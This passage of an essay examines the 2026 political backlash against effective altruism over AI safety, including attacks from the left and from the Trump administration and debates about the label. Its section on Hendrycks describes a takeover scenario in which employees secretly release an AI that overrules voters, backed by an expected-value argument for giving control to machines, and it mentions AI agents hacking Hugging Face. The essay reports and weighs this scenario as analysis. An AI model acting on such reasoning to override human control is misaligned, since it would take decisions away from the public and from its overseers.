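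These replies weaken the historical argument but not the engineering one. Many people inside the supposed bundle agree with the engineering argument. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on an effective altruist forum, describes a camp that wants binding safety standards like those for medicines and expects those standards to produce powerful but controllable tools instead of superintelligence.

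Torres (2026) continued the campaign in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announcing plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hoping that young progressives elected to Congress that month would listen to it. Others on the left focus on money. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their hoarding of wealth.

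### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The attack from the right began before the warnings of 2026. In November 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, the venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had financed with $1 billion. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had documented hundreds of groups in favour of strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to a small group of donors. She was right that these donors dominate the field, but that doesn't show that they caused the public's distrust, and polls suggest that few Americans had heard of them.

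The Trump administration joined the criticism of effective altruism after Coxon's resignation and the company heads' calls for slower progress. In mid-September 2026, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes Trump telling Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the whole thing was a hoax and the robots would not be taking over. By 17 September, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026).

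Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes the remark without a date, so Hegseth may have made it before the September campaign. His complaint was about pressure on the armed forces, not whether AI might cause extinction.

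A week after the slogan, a memo by one of Trump's political advisers began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that the adviser, who did not work in the White House, accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The open letters on AI had left out future generations, but the adviser brought them up, presumably because longtermism is much less popular than AI safety.

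The memo also named Amodei as a founder of the movement and called his connections "the Anthropic knot". He says he isn't a member. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Karnofsky, who now works there too. She has said, however, that she doesn't identify with the term "effective altruism". Some of the hostility came from Democrats. One Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

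Forlini argued in Fortune that opponents of regulation were attacking effective altruism to discredit broader anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. Effective altruists were a convenient target; in a 2024 survey, 70% leaned left, about 69% were male, and their average age was 32. But Forlini also observed that negative feeling toward AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited Politico's finding that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

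That poll can't show that worry grew during the campaign, because interviewing ended on 15 September, when the slogan was about a day old, and Forlini gives no earlier answer to the same question. Even if worry did grow, the resignation, the company heads' statements and a series of hacks by AI agents are at least as likely as the campaign to have caused it. The administration was also responding to worry that already existed. Its attacks might even have limited the increase, particularly among Trump's supporters. To find out, researchers would need to show the slogan to a random half of a large sample and compare the two halves' answers.

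The evidence that the connection damaged alliances is better. Humans First campaigns for conservative support for controls on AI. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Yet the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists' role in the campaign's origins led some of Trump's allies to wonder whether it was "astroturf", a grassroots campaign that hides wealthy backers.

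Singer, whose essay on poverty had helped to inspire the movement, answered the slogan in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He wrote that donors guided by GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, which comes to about $4,100 per life, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also cited a report in The Economist that most people familiar with the movement's principles support it. Those supporters may be few, since Rethink Priorities found in 2025 that only 1–2% of Americans know what effective altruism is.

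### Critics who fear AI themselves

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so he clearly takes the danger seriously. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, he argued that utilitarians inside AI companies are themselves a threat to humanity.

His argument starts from the total view, on which it doesn't matter who has the wellbeing. AI systems may one day be conscious. If they could feel more pleasure than people do from the same amount of electricity, and could exist in far greater numbers, a utilitarian would maximize wellbeing by giving them nearly everything. Philosophers have long called such a being a "utility monster", usually when objecting to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom call it a "super-beneficiary" and describe a compromise in which these beings receive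 99.99% of all resources and humans keep the remaining 0.01%. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. That share would still be large, since 0.01% of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's 2003 calculation is a billion stars, but Hendrycks is right that the split shows which side would win if both could not be satisfied.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 1 and a universe of blissful machines is worth 10. Someone who simply maximizes expected value should give the machines control if the chance of success is above 10%, even if failure leaves nothing alive. Hendrycks imagines a case where voters decide to keep humans in charge, but a few employees secretly release an AI that can overrule the voters. The employees do this because they think the AI's values are better than the public's.

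Hendrycks doesn't claim that particular employees want this, and concedes that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. His main numerical evidence comes from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Critch estimates that another 5% think AI will be fitter to survive and that we should accept our replacement. He didn't get these figures from a survey. Hendrycks also lists friendships and marriages between Anthropic's leaders and prominent effective altruists, but these ties don't show what any of them would do with a superintelligence.

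A more practical reply is that a utilitarian who wants happy machines has as much reason as anyone to fear badly controlled ones, because an AI with arbitrary goals would probably not fill the universe with happiness. So for now she and Hendrycks want the same research done. They would disagree later, once people knew how to control AI and had to decide what it should do, but by then it might be too late to ask who was involved.

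Hendrycks wants the government to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" when AI can do more of the companies' research. Officials would probably have to test employees' moral beliefs to do that. He also recommends Eigenism, a theory in which people give more weight to the wellbeing of those they are more closely connected to. That protects humans from replacement by machines, but it gives rich donors less reason to buy bednets for strangers' children.

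Two months later the same magazine published Williams (2026), *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The planned sale of Anthropic's shares makes the charge of entanglement more pressing. Torres, who regards Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation, expects the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. A charity whose donors hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares would shrink its own budget if it campaigned successfully to halt AI development. Even sincere staff at such a charity could find reasons to prefer voluntary commitments to a ban.

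This is a good reason to look closely at what such donors fund, but it is not yet evidence that they have softened anyone's position. Amodei has proposed legal limits on his own company, though he opposes a general pause. Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo and others in the wider network want to go much further, and they say so despite friendships with Anthropic's staff.

Effective altruists usually answer that critics mistake one part of the movement for the whole. The movement has no leader, and Robinson told the news agency AFP, in a report republished by eNCA, that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety", since global health has received much more money than AI for many years. That may change if Coefficient Giving's spending on AI reaches the $1 billion forecast for 2026. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to kill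 everyone are a loud minority even within AI safety. Most of the people she knows in the field work on subjects such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. She suspects that many of the loudest say the risk is higher than they believe it is, to get others to act.

### Does it matter where a worry comes from?

Much of the criticism in September 2026 concerned the kind of people who worried about AI risk. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines a country that ignores its aviation engineers and pays eccentric bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. As an argument that AI is safe, the analogy works only if a dangerous AI is about as likely as a dog with thumbs, which is the point in dispute. It is a better argument about who should write the rules, because someone can believe the danger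 is real and still want experienced safety engineers in charge.

Josh Marshall wrote in Talking Points Memo that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using ERL to mean effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. A claim about what a machine will do is true or false regardless of who makes it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, it made no difference to the company whether the first person to predict such a thing held odd views on other subjects.

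The source matters more when we have to take someone's word. A reader might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and think an insider is three times as likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real. Hearing the alarm should then raise her estimate to 25%. If she later learns that this insider would have raised it whatever he had seen at work, she should go back to 10%, but no lower, because she has lost evidence for the danger without gaining any against it. Goertzel's account of Coxon as a believer who joined the industry with his mind made up justifies at most this return to the original estimate. Goertzel himself thought the fear seemed heartfelt.

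Agreement among researchers is also weaker evidence when their views share an origin. If a hundred researchers fear AI because they have all read *Superintelligence*, their agreement adds little to the arguments in the book. Open Philanthropy chose some of its scholars partly for their values, so agreement among them is weak evidence too. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a broader sample, a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some of them must have read Bostrom, but longtermists can't have shaped the opinions or paid the salaries of all of them.

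Alexander was answering a different suspicion, that companies spread fear to raise their share prices or escape competition. He pointed out that their leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point to Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, though he acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. This is a strong reply to the charge of profiteering, but it makes the other accusation more plausible, because men who were worried before they had companies are more likely to have learned that fear from the circles Trump's adviser was complaining about.

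A speaker's interests are most directly relevant to his proposals. Amodei may be right about the danger and still favour a waiting period that suits Anthropic better than its smaller rivals. Readers can check this by asking who would have to wait and who would enforce it. Hendrycks's worry about values similarly concerns whom to trust with a powerful AI, regardless of how likely that AI is to escape control.

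The same standard applies to the movement's defenders. The 340,000 lives Singer cites in his reply are good evidence that effective altruists aren't heartless, but success against malaria doesn't show that they are right about AI. His better argument is that they warned a decade ago that AI might not do what we want, and that the hacks of 2026 bore them out. This is evidence of their ability to predict AI risks, but the record is short and the hacks were far less serious than extinction.

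### Dropping the label

Many organisations had begun to avoid the words "effective altruism" before the White House started using them. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, describes local groups taking neutral names, university groups turning into clubs for AI safety or "AI security", and people who once called themselves effective altruists now saying only that they work on AI. 80,000 Hours, which had advised graduates on choosing between causes, now concentrates on AI. Its critics inside the movement took this to mean that it thought the comparison between causes was finished.

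There is a reasonable case for dropping the label. The essay's author accepts that a label brings unwanted associations, and that nobody working on AI should have to advertise the philosophy that led them there. A senator's adviser or a chip engineer can care about AI without having an opinion on factory farming. Olvera adds that many newcomers never had the label, because they joined out of concern about AI and came through the field's own training programmes. She says many people now would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

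The essay's main objection is that people can forget why they started. Its author had met impressive graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. The course's most accessible reading on AI's risks began with discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars. Critics who say that extinction crowds out present harms might welcome this, but for a longtermist it is a serious failure, because the course was meant to produce people who would work on the largest risks. One commenter suggested that people gain status inside the movement by reducing existential risk, but in Washington they gain it by working on whatever is in the news, and that after a while they may not notice that their goals have changed.

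The author sees a difference between keeping quiet about effective altruism and disparaging it in public, and thinks disparaging it is a mistake. Journalists will find the connection anyway, and if the philosophy sounds disreputable, so will the work that came out of it. Humans First is an example of a related problem. A neutral name helps a group recruit people who would never join an effective altruist campaign, but when the group's history comes out, the name can look like an attempt to hide it.

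In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill writes that some people heavily involved in AI safety see effective altruism as a legacy movement that can be left to fade away, while others want it to return to global poverty, animal welfare and effective giving. He rejects both views and wants working toward a good transition to advanced AI to be part of the movement's identity, which would tie its reputation to that of AI safety more openly than before. Robinson also prefers openness and thinks the scrutiny gives the movement a chance to explain itself, because "people are curious to learn about us now".
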